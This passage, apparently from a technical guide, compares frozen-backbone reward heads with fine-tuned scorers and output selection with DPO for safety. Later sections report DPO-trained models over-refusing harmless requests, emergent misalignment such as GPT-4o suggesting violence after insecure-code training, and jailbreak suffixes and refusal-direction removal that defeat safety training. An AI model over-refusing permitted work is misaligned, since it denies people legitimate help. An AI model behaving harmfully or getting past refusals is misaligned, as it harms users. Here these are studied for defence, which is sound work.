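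A head works only with the backbone it was trained on. Another model's hidden states may have a different length, and even when the length is the same, the directions in them have different meanings. McKenzie and colleagues had to choose a new layer and train a new probe for each model they tried. The probes performed similarly, with a mean AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B.

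Developers can reuse the experts' labels after changing the backbone because the experts judged the text. The developers can run the saved preference pairs through the new model, train a new head and set a new threshold. If the generator has also changed, developers need some new responses from it, at least for testing.

A quick replacement is the method of Sadhu and colleagues, who subtract the average hidden state of the unacceptable examples from that of the acceptable ones and use the result as $w$. Ten labelled pairs from the same field are enough to fit this direction, though choosing the layer and threshold takes more labelled data.

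If training keeps changing the generator, developers may want to update the scorer too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, which does this without retraining the scorer's backbone. A small attention module combines the generator's current hidden states with the frozen backbone's output, and a scoring head turns the result into a reward. After each round of generator training, R2M trains only the module and the head on the new responses. For the Llama models in the experiments, the module has about 34 million trained parameters, many more than a linear head.

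The original reward model ordered 72.3% of test pairs correctly. Adding the untrained module lowered this to 68.3% with a Qwen generator and 69.2% with a Llama generator, but training raised it to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. Updating only the scoring head, without the module, gave mixed results. With one training algorithm, it raised the Llama generator's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 31.0%, while R2M raised it to 34.5%. On a summarisation task, it lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%.

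These updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-reward response as preferred and the lowest-reward one as rejected. This lets the scorer adapt to the generator's new style, but if it already gives higher rewards to the wrong responses, the updates may reinforce the mistake. Experts therefore still need to label some new responses from time to time. R2M's loss is also designed to push the rewards for each prompt further apart, so a threshold set before an update may no longer flag the same share of responses and has to be reset.

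## Choosing between a frozen and a fine-tuned scoring model

Training the scorer's backbone along with the head can create features that the frozen hidden states lack. But the scorer can then no longer reuse the generator's hidden states, which is the main saving of a reward head. Fine-tuned scorers usually do better on responses like the training pairs, but they can do worse on unfamiliar ones, even when the original hidden states were good. The best-known explanation is feature distortion.

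### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning usually starts with a good backbone and a head whose weights are random or zero. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show why this can cause trouble. In their mathematical model, a linear backbone turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a linear head $v$ turns the features into a score. For a training example with the correct score $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

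$$2\,(v \cdot Bx - y)\, v\, x^\top$$

Every update to $B$ is therefore a multiple of some training input. The backbone does not change in directions orthogonal to every training input, but the head changes for all inputs.

For example, let the first number in $x$ measure the quality of advice about phishing and the second the quality of advice about passwords. The correct score is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained backbone computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is a perfect feature. All the training examples are about phishing, so they look like $(1, 0)$ and have a correct score of 2. If the backbone is frozen, the head learns $v = 2$, which also gives the correct score for passwords.

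If we now train both parts from $v = 0$, the backbone's weight for phishing, $b$, starts at 1 and can change, but its weight for passwords stays at 1. When the steps are very small, $v^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, because $v$ changes in proportion to $b$ and $b$ in proportion to $v$. Training stops when $vb = 2$, which gives $v \approx 1.25$ and $b \approx 1.60$. The score for $(1, 0)$ is then correct, but good advice about passwords scores 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early lowers the password score further, since $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 1.25.

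Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained features are nearly ideal and the new inputs vary in directions missing from the training data, freezing the backbone gives much lower error on those inputs than fine-tuning does at any point in training. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning gives lower error on inputs like the training data.

They then tested ten distribution shifts in image recognition, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe. The table shows average accuracy.

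| Training method | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen backbone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The frozen backbone outperformed fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The two exceptions were designed to match the original data as closely as possible. Fine-tuning also did better under shift when the pretrained features came from an older, weaker method.

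The last row of the table shows the paper's remedy, which is to train the head on the frozen backbone and then start fine-tuning from that head. In the phishing example, this means starting with $v = 2$, where the error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. On one of the image sets, this shifted the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

The evidence is weaker for the mechanism than for the effect. On the same image set, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small for a theory in which the problem comes from changing some features and not others. All the experiments used images, and the smallest training set had about 20,000 of them.

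### The same comparison with preference pairs

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for reward models in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They compared three scorers, using gemma-2B-it as the backbone. For the frozen scorer, they trained only a small nonlinear head. For the fine-tuned scorer, they added LoRA to the backbone and started with a random linear head. The third scorer, GRM, is fine-tuned with regularisation. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each scorer ranked correctly.

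| Training pairs | Scorer | Same source as training | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
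| | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The last two columns are tests under distribution shift. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains people's choices between chatbot answers. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen scorer scores 3.7 points higher than the fine-tuned one on HHH-Alignment, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of feature distortion. With more pairs, the fine-tuned scorer does better on every test.

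The win at 8,000 pairs is weak evidence. HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so the 3.7-point lead amounts to about eight of them, and the two scorers are level on MT-Bench. The evidence is clearer that the frozen scorer gains little from more labels. With 50 times as many pairs, its accuracy on familiar data rises from 62.2% to 63.8%, while the fine-tuned scorer's rises from 66.1% to 72.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are not sufficient for learning preferences. That is a fair conclusion about this 2-billion-parameter model, though the head might have done better with features from a layer before the last.

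A developer with a thousand pairs has far fewer than this comparison covers. The trend suggests that fine-tuning would help less with so little data. SparseRM's results with about 1,000 pairs are consistent with this, since small heads mostly matched or beat reward models trained with LoRA.

### Limiting the distortion

GRM keeps the component that predicts the next token and attaches the reward head to the same hidden states. The training loss is

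$$(1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\right)$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\pi(y^+ \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the preferred response, and $\alpha$ is only 0.01. If training changed the hidden states so much that the model could no longer write the preferred responses, $L_{\text{text}}$ would rise. The text loss therefore keeps the hidden states close to ones that support ordinary writing, while still letting them adapt.

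With 8,000 pairs, GRM beat both other scorers on all three tests. It also did better in best-of-$k$ selection. Yang and colleagues trained scorers on 20,000 pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, had them choose among up to 405 responses, and scored the choices with the stronger model. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, choosing with GRM raised the average score by 1.5, while choosing with an ordinary fine-tuned scorer raised it by 0.5.

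The method doesn't work with every backbone. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of regularisation to two Llama models, using 400,000 pairs from the same collection. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.7% on familiar pairs and from 74.1% to 77.4% on RewardBench. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 68.3% to 65.6% on familiar pairs and from 72.8% to 71.2% on RewardBench. A developer who tries GRM should therefore keep an ordinary fine-tuned scorer for comparison. Training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model, as Kumar and colleagues did, is simpler and needs no extra loss, but Yang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include it.

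Developers can also avoid the random head by having the model answer in words. Wang and colleagues trained models to read two responses and predict "A" or "B" using their existing output component. The 8-billion-parameter version was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on familiar pairs (66.8% against 69.3%) but more accurate on RewardBench (80.0% against 74.1%). Feature distortion would produce this pattern, but these models also see both responses at once, which may explain it equally well. Other researchers found little difference between a new head and an answer in words for classifying single prompts, where that advantage disappears, though they tested much smaller models.

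### Training only the head against LoRA

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful newer comparison in an appendix to *Less is Enough*, a paper about synthetic data. They tested several methods of generating training examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each method's examples, once with LoRA and once with the backbone frozen. For seven of these methods, they report both results on the four parts of RewardBench. Each method supplied 300 synthetic preference pairs, and the goal was helpfulness in conversation. The table shows accuracy for their own method and the average over all seven.

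| Part of RewardBench | Their method: head only | Their method: LoRA | All seven: head only | All seven: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 82.7% | 94.4% | 76.4% | 87.5% |
| Difficult chat | 69.6% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| Safety | 74.3% | 75.6% | 66.6% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning | 72.5% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 64.2% |
| Average | 74.8% | 76.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% |

The overall averages are almost the same, but LoRA was better on ordinary chat with all seven datasets, by 11 points on average, and worse on reasoning with all seven, by 6 points. Chat is closest to the training data, and reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code, is furthest from it. These results support feature distortion more strongly than the HHH-Alignment result does, because they repeat across seven datasets. They don't prove that it is the mechanism, since a LoRA scorer might also learn a preference for chatty answers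 that causes errors on mathematics.

On a different task, LoRA outperformed a head alone under distribution shift. Li, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmless requests from deliberate provocations, then tested them on ToxicChat's real user prompts, about 7% of which are toxic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct flags over all detection rates and would be about 7% for random flagging. When trained on their own synthetic data, LoRA reached 62.6% and the head alone 49.1%. LoRA also scored higher with each of the other six training datasets. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that the way of combining tokens and layers made a large difference on ToxicChat, which suggests that a head with better inputs would have closed some of the gap.

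Neither comparison was set up to get the best performance from the head. For reward modelling, the head and the LoRA version used the same learning rate, although the head has so few weights that a developer could fully train it at many settings in minutes.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the learning rate

A developer who decides to train the backbone must choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained models with 400 million weights on 29,095 examples to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They repeated most runs with 15 random seeds, which few such comparisons do.

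At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. With the encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt in both directions, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA scored 82.6%. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the original. At that rate, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well within the 2-point margin they had decided in advance was too small to matter. LoRA was also much more sensitive to a poorly chosen rate. At five times the original rate, its validation accuracy dropped to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning.

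For a scorer with this much data, LoRA is probably as good as full fine-tuning if the developer tunes the learning rate. The result is also a reason for caution about every comparison in this section, because one method's 2-point advantage may come from its learning rate.

Alderete and colleagues compared their small trained models with Ministral 3 8B, which is about 20 times larger and was prompted to give a verdict but not trained. On prompts like the training data, the prompted model scored 76.8% and the trained models scored 78.0% to 84.6%. Under distribution shift, the prompted model mostly did better. The comparison didn't include a frozen backbone with a trained head.

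| Test | Trained 400-million-parameter models | Prompted 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to bypass safeguards, accuracy | 54.5–69.6% | 77.7% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful, wrongly flagged | 27–66% | 2.6% |
| Real user prompts, accuracy | 75.4–86.3% | 80.2% |

Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the trained models that output a score also ranked the prompts less accurately than the larger model. The larger model may have seen the test prompts during training, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a small dedicated scorer can do better on held-out pairs and still be a poor replacement for a large model's existing knowledge. A reward head on the large model's hidden states is one way to use that knowledge without generating a written verdict.

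The gap narrowed when Alderete and colleagues trained the text-writing version of their small model to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict. LoRA's accuracy on familiar prompts rose by 4 points, and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 66% to 29%. The reason comes after the verdict, so it can affect the verdict only through training. Training with a fixed sentence of similar length didn't improve accuracy, and training with reasons borrowed from other prompts gave about half the gain. As with GRM's text loss, learning to write relevant text seems to improve the features used for judging. Part of the 4-point gain may again come from the learning rate, since halving it improved the model without reasons by 1.7 points.

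### Freezing part of the model

Developers can also freeze part of the backbone and train the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this option, with mixed results. The table shows how partial freezing changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, outputs a score | −2.7 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| 8B, answers in words | −1.4 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
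| 3B, outputs a score | −5.3 | −2.3 | −8.6 |
| 3B, answers in words | −1.6 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

Freezing always lowered accuracy on familiar pairs. Under distribution shift, it usually helped the larger model and always hurt the smaller one. The theory could explain this difference, because preserving features is only worthwhile if they are good, and the larger model probably has better ones. Two backbones are too few to establish this, but it is consistent with the results for Yang and colleagues' frozen 2-billion-parameter scorer, which hardly improved with more data.

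### Anthropic's comparison of probes and retrained layers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* reports the widest comparison of this kind, made at Anthropic in 2025 by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They wanted to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons, using less computation than a separate classifier. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and included requests disguised in ways such as code or other languages. The test prompts were about 4,000 harmful ones with both familiar and new disguises, 2,500 that people had used to break an earlier system, and a set of harmless ones, including many borderline cases.

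They tried three linear probes on the frozen model:

- The mean probe uses mean pooling.
- The moving-average probe uses the same kind of training but scores each token separately when in use. It keeps a running average, $a_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, a_{t-1}$, where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, and returns the highest value. One token with a score of 1 among zeros gives 0.5, and four in a row give 0.94, so a short harmful passage stands out even in a long prompt.
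- The suffix probe adds a question to the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the hidden state of the last token. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant information there.

They also retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of a copy of the model to answer the suffix question with "harmful" or "not". The earlier layers are shared with the original, so the main model's behaviour doesn't change and a single retrained layer adds little computation. For comparison, they trained four smaller models and the full-sized one as separate classifiers.

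High-stakes use requires few false alarms, so detection was measured at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with equal weight given to each tenfold range. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest. The compute figures are partly illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|
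| Mean probe | 0.1% |
| Smallest separate model | 0.6% |
| Second-smallest separate model | 2% |
| Moving-average and suffix probes, about equal | 0.1% and 3% |
| Third-smallest separate model | 9% |
| One retrained layer and the largest of the smaller models, about equal | 4.25% and 25% |
| Full-sized separate model | 100% |

The moving-average probe did better than a separate model that used 20 times as much compute. The mean probe, which differs only in how it combines tokens, did worse than every separate model. Retraining one layer closed most of the remaining gap to the full-sized classifier, and retraining more layers did not clearly help further.

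On data like the training set, the retrained layers did much worse than fully trained models with the same test performance. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that building on the largest model improves generalisation in a way that can't be seen from the training data. A developer who chose between these classifiers by their loss on held-out training examples would have picked the wrong one.

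Training all the layers of the full-sized model did no visible harm here, even though the tests included new kinds of attack. Feature distortion may occur only under conditions that were absent from this experiment. The training set was large and varied, and the classifier answered in words, so it had no randomly initialized head to distort the features.

The study didn't test the detectors against direct attacks, and a probe could be easier to fool than a separate model because it depends on the hidden states of the model under attack. The smaller models might also have improved with more training data. Anthropic's results also don't show that retraining a layer would work for a reward model with only 1,000 preference pairs. One layer of Llama 3 8B has about 218 million weights, or 218,000 per pair.

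### Deciding for a particular domain

With about a thousand pairs, the frozen backbone is the sensible starting point because fine-tuning takes far more computation. Training with LoRA on 40,000 pairs took Yang and colleagues about 30 GPU-hours for a 2-billion-parameter scorer and 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Whether the head is still improving matters more than the number of pairs alone.

When the head stops improving too early, the developer can give the backbone the written criterion and both responses and ask which is better. This helps show whether the hidden state lacks the information or the head cannot extract it. If the model usually picks the right response and the head doesn't, the information exists somewhere in the model, and the developer can try another layer or add a question at the end, as in the suffix probe. This was probably the case for the frozen Qwen models that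 beat their own reward heads at reading comprehension. If the prompted model also fails, a better head is unlikely to help much, and the remaining options are to train the backbone or find a stronger one.

The stronger model can be a published reward model. *RewardUQ* found that frozen-backbone methods worked much better on a model already trained on preferences. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from general training followed by a little fine-tuning. Their GRAM model is trained first to write pairs of responses and then on general preferences. After fine-tuning on 3,000 summary pairs, it reached 75.6% accuracy on summaries, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on the full set of 92,000.

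If the developer trains the backbone, the comparison with the frozen model should include a whole topic left out of training, because Li, Wu and colleagues' results show that performance can improve near the training data while getting worse elsewhere. That tradeoff can be acceptable for a product that will receive only one kind of request, but it usually isn't for a safety filter, because its users choose what to send.

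A small test set can't reliably detect small differences in accuracy. Suppose two scorers disagree about which response is better on 15% of the test pairs, and one is 1.5 points more accurate. By the rule used earlier for comparing heads, it takes roughly 2,700 test pairs to distinguish this gap from chance. With 300 pairs, the gap would have to be about 4.5 points. If fine-tuning gains less than that on a 300-pair test, the developer has no good reason to pay for a second model.

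## Choosing between selecting outputs and fine-tuning the generator

Selection changes which of the generator's responses reach the user without changing its probabilities, while fine-tuning changes those probabilities, including for prompts outside the field. In the Q-Probe experiment, selection beat DPO and nearly matched KTO, but each method had its own training set. Deng and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they used the same reward head to select responses and to guide fine-tuning.

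### One reward head used both ways

Deng and colleagues trained one linear classifier per layer on the last token's hidden state, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. A learned gate weights the classifiers' outputs and combines them into a single score, $R$. They first used $R$ for best-of-$k$ selection.

For fine-tuning, the head first ranks newly sampled responses to form preference pairs. It then sets how confident the training should be about each pair:

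$$\gamma = \sigma\left(7.5\,(R^+ - R^-)\right)$$

If $\Delta$ stands for the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss, the new loss has the same form as the one for split expert votes:

$$-\gamma \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\gamma)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Training therefore stops increasing the generator's preference, $\sigma(\Delta)$, once it matches the head's confidence. A score gap of 0.2 sets the target at 82%, and a gap of 1 sets it at 99.9%. With plain DPO, the target is 100% for every pair.

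Fine-tuning shifts the generator's hidden states, so Deng and colleagues also update the head on every batch. These updates can keep the head working without correcting its mistakes, because the head itself ranked the pairs in each batch.

The table shows the share of unsafe responses, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts and two judge models. The last row shows results for a method that uses more compute because it keeps sampling new responses during training and ranks them with a reward model of 7 billion weights.

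| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1% | 38.4% | 26.1% |
| Selection with the head | 25.1% | 36.3% | 14.4% |
| Plain DPO | 25.7% | 25.7% | 10.8% |
| DPO weighted by the head | 21.4% | 24.6% | 7.2% |
| DPO with repeated sampling | 17.1% | 22.6% | 4.8% |

The 7.2% is the mean of the six published results for Qwen, although the original table lists 5.9%. Two of those six results are identical to those for plain DPO, which may be a copying error.

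Selection and plain DPO perform about equally well on Llama-2-7B, and DPO is 3.6 points better on Qwen. On Llama-2-13B, selection barely helped. The problem was probably the head's selection rather than the generator, which produced safe responses 62% of the time, so most sets of samples should have included one. The head also added little to fine-tuning on this model, where ordinary training on the preferred responses had already reached 25.0%.

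Changing the head can eliminate the benefit of selection. When Deng and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead of reading the last one, selection on Llama-2-7B left 41.6% of responses unsafe, no better than the original model. The comparison with DPO is therefore largely a test of the last-token head. All three generators were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so each method had more room to improve them than it would have with a current chat model.

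An appendix contains figures for using selection and fine-tuning together. These are the shares of unsafe responses before and after one pass through the training data:

| | Average response | Head's choice among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.4% | 20.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.2% | 12.0% |

Selecting outputs and fine-tuning the generator each cut the unsafe share by about 40%, whether or not the other was in use. Using a stronger scorer, the 7-billion-parameter reward model, lowered the share further, to 16.2% before fine-tuning and 7.0% after it. The results after fine-tuning seem to come from about 500 prompts, so the 12.0% figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

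Deng and colleagues estimate that head-weighted DPO takes about 5% more computation than plain DPO and about 300 times less than repeated sampling. The second figure overstates the savings because it assumes that the generator reprocesses the whole text for every new token, whereas standard software stores the results for earlier tokens. Fine-tuning with the head lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.9% to 43.5%, while plain DPO left it unchanged.

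### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can help with prompts where selection fails because the generator almost never writes an acceptable response. If fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable responses from 1% to 20%, a single sample would be acceptable more often than the best of 16 from the original generator, and 16 samples would include an acceptable response 97% of the time. Fine-tuning also avoids the repeated computation of best-of-$k$, since the generator needs only one sample per answer.

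DPO doesn't guarantee this improvement, because its loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start with a probability of 1%. If training lowers them to 0.5% and 0.1%, the loss falls even though the preferred response is now half as likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody has rated. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) reports this effect, called likelihood displacement, in Gemma-2 trained with DPO.

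Fine-tuning also has the advantage of adding no separate component that can be bypassed. A reward head offers no protection if an attacker obtains the generator's weights or an engineer connects an application directly to the generator. But safety training can also be removed from the weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that disabled refusals by removing a single direction from a model's weights.

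### Refusing too much after preference training

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight models with 7 to 12 billion weights on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared DPO, the alternative IPO, and their own method, Suan. The table shows averages over the eight models. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | HarmBench: unsafe responses | XSTest: refusals | OR-Bench: refusals | MMLU accuracy |
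|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 59.0% |
| Then DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 54.6% |
| Then IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Then Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 57.7% |

DPO prevented most unsafe responses but made the models refuse many harmless requests. Refusals rose for every model, reaching 13.6–37.4% on XSTest and 11.1–45.4% on OR-Bench. For example, a Mistral model trained with DPO refused to explain how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching.

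Suan limits likelihood displacement with a penalty on each response in the pair:

$$\log \cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero if the response's probability stays the same and grows if it rises or falls. The penalty is 0.06 when the probability is halved and 0.55 when it is divided by ten. DPO has no separate penalty of this kind.

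The comparison favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings partly on XSTest and used default settings for the other methods. All the methods used a form of LoRA with one fairly high learning rate. The results show that over-refusal can be severe after DPO, but not that it is unavoidable.

The training data may have contributed to the increase in refusals as much as DPO did. Each pair set a safe response against an unsafe one, so the data included no pairs in which a refusal was the worse response. A reward head trained on the same pairs could learn the same shortcut. Deng and colleagues found that best-of-$k$ selection also increased partial refusals on XSTest, both with their head and with a full reward model.

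With selection, however, the number of samples limits the damage. If the generator refuses 2% of harmless requests, four samples include a refusal at most 8% of the time, and 16 samples at most 28%. Even a head that always chose refusals could not exceed these rates. A badly set threshold could exceed them, because it can block every response.

### Effects outside the training domain

Fine-tuning can also change responses in fields the preference pairs don't cover. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. After supervised training and DPO, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 89.9% of a judge model's comparisons on Reddit posts but only 58.1% on news.

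This gap is not evidence that training did harm, because the original model had almost the same gap, winning 45.0% and 16.0%. Training raised the win rate for both kinds of summary by more than 40 points.

The same study found a real loss in a safety experiment that trained OLMo-3-7B on cybercrime prompts with ORPO, a relative of DPO. The share of responses that a moderation system accepted rose from 35.9% to 47.7% on cybercrime but fell from 48.2% to 41.9% on violence. Training again started from a base model, and some of its early responses may have passed only because they didn't answer the question. Still, the fall suggests that testing only the hazard used for fine-tuning can miss losses on others.

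A learned style can also carry over into other domains. One model learned from an engineering forum's preferences and then answered cooking questions. It described the vegetables under a roasting turkey mostly as a way to absorb fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. The model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6% when the judge also had to consider whether answers suited a cooking forum.

### Losing safety while learning a profession

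Specialist training can weaken refusals even when every training example is harmless, though the evidence is mixed on how much. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights on medical, legal or financial data. Among the models that already had safety training, the share of 200 harmful requests that they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after medical training. Gemma also became less accurate on TruthfulQA after medical and financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly after legal and financial training.

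None of the three remedies in that study made the safety-trained models refuse more harmful requests. DPO on general safety pairs and merging in a separately trained safety adapter both had almost no effect. Mixing safe responses into the professional training data raised the rate of unrefused requests by an average of 9.6 points.

Larger medical models also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original model, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ordinary LoRA training on medical exam questions.

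Simple tests can miss such weaknesses. Chhabra and colleagues examined a medical version of Llama-2-7B-chat that refused all 100 plainly harmful requests. An automated attack that searches for text to add to a request still succeeded 31% of the time. To repair the model, they took the difference between the original model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, called the refusal direction $r$, and changed selected weight matrices to

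$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top W$$

The repair changes a matrix's output from $h$ to $h + \alpha (r \cdot h)\, r$, which strengthens whatever part of $h$ already lies along the refusal direction $r$. In an early test, this change cut the attack's success rate to 4%. The full method restricts the change to directions that are active on harmful prompts. The repair needs no retraining, but it produces another altered generator to test.

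The scoring method can also distort such results. Paramkusham's first program searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes and missed those with curly ones, so it overstated Llama's rate of unrefused requests several times over. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers to safety prompts, and that automated judges rate these answers unreliably. The paper's conclusions changed with the choice of benchmark and judge.

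### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models deliberately misaligned with medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside the training field.

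Researchers disagree about how general emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. With medical data, early stopping avoided the related spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Recoveries that had seemed rapid largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

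In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good responses, and the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. This is the most relevant result for a developer with sound preference pairs, such as a hospital that trains on good medical answers, because its situation matches that of the controls.

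The main danger is a mistake in handling the data. A developer who misreads "selected" in a harmlessness dataset and runs DPO would train the generator to write the more harmful responses. Training a reward head with the same mistake can be just as dangerous in use, but it leaves the generator unchanged, and the developer can correct a linear head by reversing the sign of its weights.

### What a frozen generator offers a regulated user

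A hospital or bank may have to document how it tested a model before using it. If the generator stays frozen, earlier test results still apply, provided that the prompts, software and sampling settings are similar. An error rate measured in those tests also puts an upper limit on how often selection can return that error, a guarantee that fine-tuning lacks. For example, if a dangerous error occurs in one response in 10,000, a set of eight samples will contain it at most eight times in 10,000, so best-of-8 cannot return it more often than that, however bad the reward head is.

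The limit is useful only for rare errors, because an error that occurs in 10% of responses could appear in up to 57% of the selected ones. The complete system therefore needs new tests of the responses users will receive, the threshold, the rate of wrongly blocked answers, and what happens when the head fails or the software skips it.

Removing the head restores the original behaviour immediately, though a developer can also undo fine-tuning by detaching an unmerged LoRA adapter or returning to a saved copy of the original model. The larger difference is in what needs retesting after an update. A new head requires new tests of the responses it selects or blocks. Fine-tuning the generator also requires repeating the generator's own tests, including those outside the field, and refitting any head that reads its hidden states.

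Separate heads can also be retrained independently. A hospital could use one head for psychiatry and another for cardiology on the same generator, and retraining the psychiatry head would not affect cardiology answers. The hospital would need a reliable way to choose the right head for each question, and to test the system on questions that belong to both fields or neither.

### Learned prefixes

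A learned prefix changes what the model writes without changing its weights. The prefix is a short sequence of trained vectors, placed before the prompt, that the model processes like tokens. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, used 50 such vectors, which for Llama-2-7B means training $50 \times 4{,}096$, or about 205,000, parameters. They first trained the prefix to reproduce a safer model's responses, then used DPO to favour those responses over the original model's.

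On provocative prompts, the prefix reduced a toxicity score from about 0.78 to 0.24. LoRA reduced it to 0.21 but trained about 200 times as many parameters. The prefix added 2.5% to the computation for each response and LoRA added 24%, although merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights would remove LoRA's overhead.

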